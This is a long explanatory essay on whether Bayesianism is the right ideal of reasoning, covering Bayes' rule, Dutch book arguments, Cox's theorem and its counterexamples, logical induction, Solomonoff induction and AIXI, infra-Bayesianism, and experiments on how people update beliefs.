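# Is Bayesianism the right ideal of reasoning for humans, AI and AI-risk forecasting?

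## What Bayesianism claims and the theorems offered for it

Bayesianism is the theory that rational belief comes in degrees, that these degrees should obey the mathematics of probability, and that a reasoner should revise them using a formula named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Statisticians have argued for generations over how the formula should be used. Since the late 2000s, Bayesianism has also been the working philosophy of LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality and AI, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum and co-founded the institute, holds that Bayesian reasoning is the standard by which all human and machine reasoning succeeds or fails. Many statisticians and philosophers, and some AI-safety researchers, reject that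 view.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. According to *Bayesianism*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, every variety of Bayesianism treats probabilities as subjective degrees of belief, which people often measure by willingness to bet. Frequentists, the main rival school, use "probability" only for how often something happens over a long run of repeated trials. Bayesians assign a probability to a given hypothesis being true, but frequentists hold that it has none because it is either true or false.

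Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, a proposition that must be true gets credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

### Bayes' rule

A prior is a credence before some evidence comes in, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, gives a medical example. In a screening, 20% of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 ill ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive. Since 18 of these 42 patients are ill, a positive result raises the probability of illness from a prior of 20% to a posterior of about 43%.

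The same sum is quicker in odds. There is one ill patient for every four healthy ones, which gives prior odds of 1 : 4. A positive result is three times as likely from an ill patient as from a healthy one, and this figure, 90% divided by 30%, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 3 : 4, or three chances in seven. In general, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

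where P(H | E) stands for the probability of H given E. The proof is short. By definition P(H | E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). In the ratio on the left P(E) cancels, leaving P(H and E) over P(not-H and E), and each of those is a prior multiplied by a likelihood.

The rule works for any number of hypotheses and for evidence that arrives in pieces. Arbital's second example is a bathtub of coins, where half are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time, and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips heads, tails, heads. The prior odds are 3 : 2 : 1. Each head multiplies them by 2 : 1 : 3 and each tail by 2 : 3 : 1. The final odds are 24 : 6 : 9, so the coin is fair with probability 8/13, or about 62%.

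Bayes' theorem can show which way evidence should move a credence even without exact numbers. For example, an absence of sabotage is more likely if there are no saboteurs than if there are, so it must lower the credence in a conspiracy, whatever the exact probabilities. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, reasoned the other way in February 1942, when he told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all because it suggested a coordinated attack to come.

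Frequentists accept this arithmetic and use Bayes' rule themselves when the prior is a measured rate of disease, but they object when the prior is someone's opinion.

### Strong Bayesianism, Jaynes and the Sequences

A person can use Bayesian methods without adopting a philosophy. The blogger nostalgebraist, whom the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), uses "weak Bayesianism" for the belief that these methods are very often the right tool in statistics or machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the belief that they are the one correct way to do science and inductive inference in general, and that other methods work only because of their Bayesian ingredient.

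Yudkowsky argued for the strong view in the Sequences, a series of essays from 2006 to 2009. He wrote in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) that he had thought of Bayes' rule as a neat tool until he read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways, get the same answer each time, and then find the invalid step that had led other people to different answers. Yudkowsky came to see probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox".

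For Jaynes, probability extends ordinary logic to propositions one is unsure about, so it applies to single cases. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) gives the example of ten trials in which the long-run chance of eight or more successes is 0.46. If the first six trials produce only three successes, eight is no longer possible. The 0.46 is still correct for the long run, but it doesn't help anyone watching this run. Jaynes thought that nearly all real problems of scientific inference are of this kind.

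Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* (2008) opens with another of Jaynes's examples. Two medical researchers test the same treatment. One planned to stop after 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both end up with 100 patients and 70 cures. Standard frequentist methods can give them different verdicts, because the second experiment could have ended in other ways than the first. A Bayesian looks only at how well each hypothesis predicts the observed data. For a true cure rate p, the probability of the results is p to the 70th power times (1 − p) to the 30th, times a constant that depends on the stopping plan but not on p, and so cancels in the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio for a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% is therefore about 8.7 to 1 for both researchers. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that a researcher's private intentions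 should alter what the data mean. Frequentists, however, want to know how often a procedure misleads people over many uses, and a researcher who stops only on good news will mislead people more often. The example is decisive only for readers who already think the right question is how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

The essay also claims that an approximate method succeeds because it is close to the exact Bayesian answer, and fails because it differs from it. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, corresponds to a Bayesian calculation with bell-curve errors and a uniform prior. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer vae disputes this example in *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025). No genuine prior reproduces the regression estimate exactly. A very wide uniform prior comes close, so here the Bayesian account approximates the frequentist method rather than the reverse. Statisticians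 also have reasons to trust regression that don't involve a prior.

Yudkowsky makes a still bolder claim in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008). He argues that a mind which starts with no information about its surroundings and ends up with true beliefs must have taken in evidence, and so must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". This is probably right, but largely because "vaguely" is so broad. Running a frequentist significance test or reading a thermometer also brings beliefs into line with the world through observation, so the argument gives no reason to write down a prior.

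### Laws and tools

An obvious objection is that the full Bayesian answer to most real questions is far beyond what any computer could calculate, let alone a person. Yudkowsky replied to this in 2008 and developed the reply in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). The later essay takes its illustration from a Twitter conversation in which the writer David Chapman described rationality as a bag of tricks that suit different situations. A toolbox thinker hears "Bayes is optimal" as advice to use Bayes everywhere, and objects that different problems need different tools. Yudkowsky means it as a law that holds whether or not anyone can do the calculation. In the same way, every maze has a shortest path, even though a person lost in one may do best to keep a hand on the left wall and walk.

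His favourite comparison is the Carnot cycle, an idealised heat engine. No engine working between the same two temperatures can turn a larger share of its heat into work. A Carnot engine isn't practical, but engineers use the cycle to find where real engines lose efficiency. On this view, Bayes' rule describes the best possible update in the same sense.

This answers the objection about computing power, but it also makes the case for strong Bayesianism rest entirely on mathematics. Physicists can call the Carnot engine ideal because they have a proof that no engine working between the same two temperatures is more efficient, and a Bayesian needs a proof of the same kind. vae argues that a reasoner should want above all to approach the truth as data accumulate and to give probabilities that match how often things happen. If some non-Bayesian procedures do both as well or better, the comparison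 with Carnot fails.

In the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky says that no other update yields a higher expected score than the Bayesian one. This is a theorem for suitable scoring rules (formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known). But the expected score is calculated from the reasoner's own prior, so someone with a foolish prior will also expect to do best by updating from it. To support a stronger claim, Yudkowsky relies on what he calls coherence theorems, which link departures from probability theory to some kind of self-inflicted loss.

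### The Dutch book argument

Suppose one of two players must win a match, and a bettor has a credence of 0.6 that the first will win and 0.5 that the second will. Those credences make 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the first player wins, and 0.50 a fair price for the matching ticket on the second. If a bookmaker sells the bettor both tickets, the bettor pays 1.10 and collects 1, whoever wins. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the bettor for 0.90 and collect 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair according to the bettor's credences, that together guarantee the bettor a loss. If the bettor's credences satisfy the axioms, no such set of bets exists.

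The Dutch book argument constrains only how a person's credences at a single time relate to each other. A bettor whose credence is 0.99 that the weaker player will win and 0.01 that the stronger player will win is safe from a Dutch book, but will probably lose a lot of money.

It also doesn't cover Bayes' rule, which concerns how credences change over time. That requires a second argument, which the screening example can illustrate. Before the test, the bettor's credence that the patient is ill given a positive result is 3/7, but the bettor plans to move to 0.60 after seeing one. The bookmaker first buys from the bettor, for 3/7, a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill, with the sale cancelled if the test is negative. After a positive result, the bookmaker sells an identical ticket back for 0.60. The payouts cancel and the bettor is down 0.171. To profit from a negative result too, the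 bookmaker also sells the bettor, before the test, a side bet that pays 0.171 on a positive result. Since 42% of tests are positive, the bettor considers 0.072 a fair price for it. The bettor now loses 0.072 whatever the result. The bookmaker can guarantee this profit only if the bettor follows a fixed rule for revising beliefs and the bookmaker knows the rule in advance, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who revises their beliefs without a planned rule.

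Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, describe the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's betting set-up. You name one price for a promise to pay 1 if a proposition is true, and your opponent then chooses whether to buy the promise from you or make you buy it at that price. Real people, including bookmakers, rarely deal like this. Suppose someone will pay at most 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if a given player wins, and will sell one for no less than 0.60. If exactly one of two players must win, this person can't be made to lose for certain, because buying both tickets costs 0.80 and selling both brings in 1.20. They have no single credence in either result. A range of probabilities describes them better, and the argument doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

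It also assumes the bettor can tell which outcomes exclude each other, which is easy for a tennis match and much harder for a long chain of reasoning. Within those limits, the core of the argument is sound. Anyone who quotes one two-sided price for everything and treats a bundle of fair bets as fair must obey the axioms or accept a sure loss. Experimenters have since tested language models with such bets.

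### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox gave an argument for probability that does not involve betting. Let Bel(A | B) be a real number for how believable A is given B. Cox imposed two main conditions. How believable not-A is should depend only on how believable A is, so that Bel(not-A | B) = S(Bel(A | B)) for some function S. How believable "A and C" is should depend only on how believable A is and how believable C is once A is granted, so that Bel(A and C | B) = F(Bel(C | A and B), Bel(A | B)) for some function F. Ordinary probability meets both conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox also required S and F to be smooth. He concluded that every system of this kind is probability in different units, as percentages are.

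As Terenin and Draper reconstruct the argument, Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons about true-or-false propositions. He required it to represent uncertainty by real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent. Consistency meant that the order in which facts arrive makes no difference, that the robot takes into account everything it knows, and that the same knowledge always gives the same number. If Cox was right, such a robot has to use probability. The argument doesn't depend on betting or repeated trials, so Jaynes could speak of the probability of a single event. Yudkowsky values the theorem because it would make probability the only system that meets the requirements.

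Cox's theorem, as his followers usually stated it, is false. Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), traced the problem to one step. The proof requires F to be associative, as multiplication is, so that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The argument for this is that one can work out the believability of a long conjunction in two orders and must get the same result. But that establishes associativity only for triples of numbers that occur among the reasoner's beliefs, and with finitely many possible outcomes there are only finitely many such triples.

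Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, built his example from twelve possible outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and each group weighs far more than the one before it. The degree of belief in a set of outcomes is its share of the total weight of the outcomes under consideration, except that whenever these include all three outcomes in the last group, a tiny amount of weight δ shifts from the first of the three to the second. Each group fixes one value of F. In group 1, the first outcome has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, the first two have 5/11 of the group's weight, and the first alone has 3/11 of it, so F must give 3/11 when its inputs are 3/5 and 5/11.

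| Group | Relative weights | Value of F it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14, with the shift δ | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

If F were associative, F(x, F(y, z)) would equal F(F(x, y), z). But when x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, the first is F(3/5, 5/19) and the second is F(3/11, 11/19), which differ by δ/19. So no associative F fits these beliefs, and no rescaling turns them into probabilities, even though S(x) is exactly 1 − x and F can be as smooth as anyone likes.

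Halpern's result weakens the claim that mild common-sense conditions leave no alternative to probability. He thought it implied "Not much" about whether to use probability, for which he saw many other justifications. The beliefs in the example lie within δ of a genuine probability distribution, and he conjectured that every exception is close to one in a similar sense.

Mathematicians have repaired the theorem, but only with restrictive assumptions. The logician Jeff Paris proved a correct version in 1994 by adding an assumption about how finely plausibilities are graded. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the reasoner must have a chain of nested propositions whose conditional plausibilities come arbitrarily close to those numbers. This takes infinitely many propositions, so, as Terenin and Draper observe, this version doesn't apply to a roll of two dice. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*,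 shows that one can fix this by adding infinitely many imaginary coin tosses to the dice, or by requiring a single scale of belief for all problems. He also concedes that Cox, unlike later authors, had openly assumed that F is associative everywhere, though he thinks this assumption is too strong to count in the theorem's favour. All the versions Halpern knew of rule out a scale of belief with finitely many steps, such as seven grades from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Because the scale consists of real numbers, any two propositions must also be comparable in credibility.

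Later authors have found less awkward premises. Terenin and Draper drop the fine grading and require instead that a system of reasoning that works for an event still work when the event may be repeated. vae objects that this requirement seems frequentist. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, doesn't assume that plausibilities fall in a single order. He requires that certain changes to a proposition or to the background information not change the proposition's plausibility, and that the system keep the distinctions ordinary logic already makes. From these premises he derives probabilities that are fractions. So there are correct theorems of Cox's type, but each supports Bayesianism only for someone who accepts its premises. A reasoner who finds some pairs of propositions incomparable in plausibility can reject Cox's own version at its first step, which assigns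 a real number to every degree of belief.

### Which prior, and which hypotheses

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, concerns rules for turning data into decisions. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in some case. According to the theorem, every undominated rule is Bayesian for some prior under certain conditions, typically that the set of possible truths is closed and bounded and that the penalty for error is convex.

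vae considers this the best argument a Bayesian has. The trouble is in the words "some prior". Take a rule for estimating a quantity that ignores the data and always answers 7. In many problems nothing dominates it, because nothing does better when the truth is 7. It is Bayesian too, for a prior that is certain of 7 from the start.

The other theorems are just as permissive. If one doctor thinks 2% of the patients are ill and another thinks 20%, a positive result on the screening test will leave them with credences of about 6% and 43% that the patient is ill. Both doctors are coherent and have used Bayes' rule correctly, and no bookmaker could offer either of them a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In this case they could settle the matter by counting patients, and Yudkowsky makes the same point about breast cancer in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. More evidence would also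 bring them closer, since five independent positives on the same patient would raise their credences to 83% and 98%. But for a question about something that has never happened before, there are no past cases to count and often no equivalent of a second test.

The theorems also don't supply the hypotheses. Jaynes, a firm believer in the probability calculus, valued the ability to conceive the right hypothesis far above mathematical skill, and counted Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein among his heroes for having it. In the bathtub example, the three kinds of coin were given. If the coin actually has two heads and nobody has thought of that, Bayes' rule will still divide all of the credence among those three kinds, even though none of them is correct.

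## Where the theorems' assumptions fail: unseen implications and missing hypotheses

The Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem assume that a reasoner has a list of hypotheses and is logically omniscient, knowing every logical consequence of their beliefs. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner's credence in B must be at least as high as their credence in A, even if nobody has noticed the implication.

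### Implications that nobody has noticed

This assumption was the main target of nostalgebraist's 2017 essay, *bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost*. It is harmless for a die roll. Every hypothesis about the roll is a set of faces, and the set "2 or 5" includes "2", so "2 or 5" is automatically at least as probable as "2". But nobody defines a claim about an election as a set drawn from a complete list of possible worlds. People judge such claims one at a time, and often see how two of them are related only when they compare them.

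Someone might say there is a 98% chance that California is a US state in 2100 and, on another day, a 98% chance that the US exists in 2100. Then they notice that the first claim implies the second, so their numbers give zero probability to the US existing without California, although California could obviously secede. They can adjust one of the numbers, but many of their other opinions also bear on these two, so they should expect more surprises of the same kind. nostalgebraist doubts that such numbers describe the person's beliefs even approximately.

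A defender of Bayesianism replied on LessWrong that ordinary conditioning can handle the discovery. Suppose the person at first treats the two claims as independent. The probability is then 96.04% that both are true, 1.96% for each that it alone is true, and 0.04% that neither is. On noticing the implication, the person rules out the case where California is a US state but the US doesn't exist, and scales up the rest to total 100%. The credence that California is a US state becomes 97.96% and the credence that the US exists becomes 99.96%, which leaves a sensible 2% for secession.

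nostalgebraist answered that nobody ever held that prior. To fill in the table, a person has to ask how likely California is to be a state of a vanished country, and anyone who asks sees at once that it's impossible. The method also goes wrong with longer chains, where each claim implies the next. If every claim starts at 0.7, the last of three claims ends up at 0.95, and the last of ten at 0.99988, with no new evidence about the world. Even if all ten start at 0.5, the last rises to 91% and the first falls to 9%. Anyone can lengthen a chain by adding claims in between (California has at least 30 million people, at least 29 million, and so on), so the final credence depends on how finely someone happens to slice the question.

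The defender compared this to being shown only the coin tosses that landed heads. A Bayesian should allow for the possibility that someone selected the evidence. But a chain of implications can also build up by chance, and nostalgebraist knew of no standard Bayesian way to guard against that.

Much of Bayesian practice remains useful despite the critique. Checking for coherence is how the person in the example found out that they had forgotten about secession. nostalgebraist also thinks it useful to say that a decision isn't worth taking unless some claim is more than 97% likely, and then to ask whether it feels that likely. But the critique does weaken Yudkowsky's idea of Bayes' rule as a law, because the rule describes the best update only once somebody has laid out the hypotheses and their logical relations. That takes time and effort, and the theorems give no guidance on how much of either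 to spend.

### Logical induction

MIRI's researchers had been working on the same gap. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so a coherent reasoner must give the claim probability 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, which is incoherent.

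"Logical Induction" replaces coherence with a condition on a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. Every day a slow theorem-prover publishes more results, and computer programs trade at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where an outcome is possible if the results published so far don't rule it out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. (A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.) The Dutch book condition is stricter, because it also rules out sure profits that would take longer than the age of the universe to find.

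Garrabrant and colleagues also built an algorithm that meets the condition. It pools all the efficient traders in one fund, gives each a budget, and gives less weight to traders later in the list. On day n the algorithm searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. That is at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, which adds up to no more than a dollar. If any trader could get rich without limit, the fund would too, so no trader can.

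In the limit, this gives almost every property a Bayesian would want. Every price converges, the final prices are coherent, and the price of every theorem approaches $1. If no efficient trader can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The prices also come to reflect many patterns long before the theorem-prover confirms them.

No such guarantee holds by any particular date. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its first million days of prices are replaced with nonsense. Nobody can work out in advance how long to wait. A computable formula for how soon a theorem's price gets within a given distance of $1 would provide a mechanical test of whether any sentence is provable, and no such test exists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". nostalgebraist doesn't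 think it solves the California problem, but takes the research's existence as an admission that the problem is real. Logical induction also gives finite reasoners an exact standard that doesn't require coherence at every moment.

### When the truth is not on the list

The other assumption is realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the reasoner considers. Suppose a fair coin gives 100 heads in 200 tosses, and a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, with equal priors. Each head paired with a tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.3), which is 8/7. After 100 such pairs the odds are about 630,000 to 1. The reasoner is coherent but almost certain of something false, and more tosses will usually make them surer. They will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands tails. The ticket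 is worth 0.50, so they lose 0.10 per toss on average.

If the reasoner had given the fair coin a prior of 1% and split the rest equally, the same 200 tosses would have raised its probability to about 55%. But they would have had to think of a fair coin first. Reserving 1% for "something else" wouldn't have been enough, because Bayes' rule requires a probability of 100 heads under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify one. In *The probability of green cheese*, David Chapman argues that every practical use of probability treats a list of possibilities as complete, which statisticians call a "small-world idealization."

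A wrong list of hypotheses isn't always a disaster. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes a reasoner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. If the tosses in fact alternate between heads and tails, the reasoner's forecast settles at one half, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecasts never become reliable. After those fifteen tosses, the reasoner's probability for another tail is 11/17, or about 65%, and the next sixteen tosses all land heads. At the end of every run, the reasoner likewise thinks the run will probably continue, and it stops.

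In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious remedy, which is to include every computable hypothesis. Each computer program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The prior probability of a series of observations is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it, and predictions then follow by Bayes' rule. This method predicts as well as any computable one, apart from a limited amount of extra error. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to AIXI, an idealised agent that puts a similar prior on the environments it might be in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

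No computer can run Solomonoff's method, because no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce the next bit of output. That wouldn't trouble Yudkowsky, who wants a standard for judging reasoning rather than a procedure to follow. The choice of programming language is a harder problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, switching language can change the prior odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about 10^30. For someone who only makes predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh this difference. But an agent's beliefs also affect what data it collects. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it expects a reasonable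 reward from doing so, and never finds out that it was wrong about the alternatives.

AIXI also can't consider a world that contains AIXI, since all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't. Scaling the agent down doesn't help because, as Gelb explains, an agent can't fully specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and a world that contains the agent takes more. Gelb quotes the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who says that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

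A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't require simulation. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the function's output for one fully connected network reveals which it is. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no practical list of hypotheses will include an exact description of the universe. The objection shows that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it couldn't compute, but not that realizability holds for the world as a whole.

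Two learners playing against each other have a similar difficulty, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem. A strategy that does well against everything on a player's list of possible opponent strategies is often not on the list itself, so at least one player meets an opponent they had ruled out. Finding a general and natural list that avoids this is an open problem, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026).

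### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's answer uses imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The bettor in the previous section, with a buying price of 0.40 and a selling price of 0.60, behaves as if their set contained every probability in between. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, each hypothesis is a set of this kind. A hypothesis can therefore specify one regularity, such as every odd-numbered toss landing heads, and leave everything else open. The agent calculates each plan's expected value under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that plan, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest. If the set contains only one distribution, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

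Gelb illustrates the difference with a powerful predictor called Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is "yes". Omega asks one of them, and the player can decline to bet or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice of question is independent of how they would answer will see a good bet. But they have only a 1 in 4 chance of being right on both questions, and otherwise Omega can ask one they will get wrong. If Omega does so, their expected result is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents. The infra-Bayesian allows for every way Omega might choose, finds that any bet loses in the worst case, and declines. A Bayesian could also decline by giving enough credence to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions according to the player's answers. Gelb considers that an odd causal structure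 to believe in, but it seems quite reasonable against a known predictor.

Most of the theorems so far concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) introduced a version in which each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set every round. Regret is the total reward that the best arm guarantees over all rounds, minus what the learner receives. Kosoy proved that for a broad class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows only like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) tightened the bound so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space rather than to its square.

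Neither result came with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak supplied one in October 2026 for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. Their first learner tries the arm that looks best for a fixed number of rounds. If the average outcome doesn't fit its estimate of what the adversary can do, it revises the estimate. This gave regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved it to about √T by ending each stretch of rounds as soon as the outcomes deviate enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that cuts the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do much better. But the case is narrow. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out any efficient method.

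These theorems still assume that one of the sets on the list is correct. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than realizability, because a correct set can leave most of the world undescribed, though a vaguer set gives a weaker guarantee.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and compared it with Bayesian agents on a choice between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior for how likely a risky world was, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed only that both kinds of world were possible.

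| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a very bad prior caused, but a Bayesian with the right prior did just as well. When nearly all worlds were safe, caution lost the agent a lot of reward. The worse arm gives 0.4 less reward per round on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent typically played it 99 times. In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, and would have kept doing so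 however well the first one performed.

Infra-Bayesianism lets its user avoid choosing a prior over some possibilities, but the user still has to choose which possibilities to guard against. Aryal and colleagues tested only very small problems without multi-step planning, and their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Testing models and building them

Statisticians routinely deal with missing hypotheses, usually with simpler methods. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued for using Bayes' rule inside a model, then testing the model against the data and discarding it if it fails. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads gives 100 or more heads in 200 tosses only about three times in a thousand, so this check counts against 0.4 even though the odds favor it over 0.7 by 630,000 to 1. The check also takes into account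 results that didn't occur, such as 101 heads, a practice that Yudkowsky's argument about the two medical researchers rules out. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a claim only if they come from a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. By that standard, beating 0.7 doesn't support 0.4, since 0.4 would very probably beat 0.7 with a fair coin too. Gelman doesn't oppose Bayesian methods, and in *economists argue about bayes* (2013) he agrees that often the strongest argument against them is just that they're "not universally wonderful".

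A failed test doesn't supply a better model, and Chapman and Richard Ngo both think that most of the work of reasoning is building one. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman argues that probability extends only the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". It can't by itself express relations between several things, so a person has to keep track of what each term refers to. Van Horn, who defends Jaynes, accepts the point about logic and thinks it obvious. Chapman calls the skill of judging whether and how to apply a formal method to a situation meta-rationality. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo argues that if every physics PhD had contributed even one bit of evidence on how to unify quantum theory and gravity, halving the possibilities each time, physicists would have finished long ago. He also thinks that models and vague claims can be partly true. "The Earth is a sphere"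 is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which is absurd because there are mountains. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a Bayesian model can treat a speaker's meaning as one more unknown. If someone predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, we could know every physical fact and still be unsure whether genetically engineered descendants count as human. Ngo objects that this confuses vagueness with uncertainty, since anyone 80% confident that the Earth is a sphere would have to be at least 80% confident that there are no mountains. Wentworth has the stronger case on that example, because "roughly a sphere" implies only "roughly the same distance". But he concedes that Bayesianism by itself offers almost no help in working out what a vague claim means.

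## Experiments on how people and language models update beliefs

Experiments can show whether people or machines that break Bayes' rule also end up with less accurate beliefs or worse decisions. But the mere fact that people break the rule doesn't show that it is a bad ideal, just as people's mistakes in addition don't count against arithmetic.

De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller error whatever happens. The error is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the outcome (1 for the winner, 0 for the loser). The bettor in the Dutch book example had credences of 0.6 and 0.5 that the first and second player would win, so the error is 0.41 if the first player wins and 0.61 if the second does. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower these errors to 0.405 and 0.605. That is an improvement of only 0.005, while a coherent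 bettor who is certain that the wrong player will win has an error of 2. The theorem doesn't show how much incoherence matters in practice.

### People

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and for which 5% of healthy people test positive. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%. People who make this mistake pay attention to the test but ignore how rare the disease is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

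The wording of such problems strongly affects how people solve them. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people similar problems either as percentages or as counts of cases. People reached 16% of their answers by Bayesian reasoning when given percentages and 46% when given counts.

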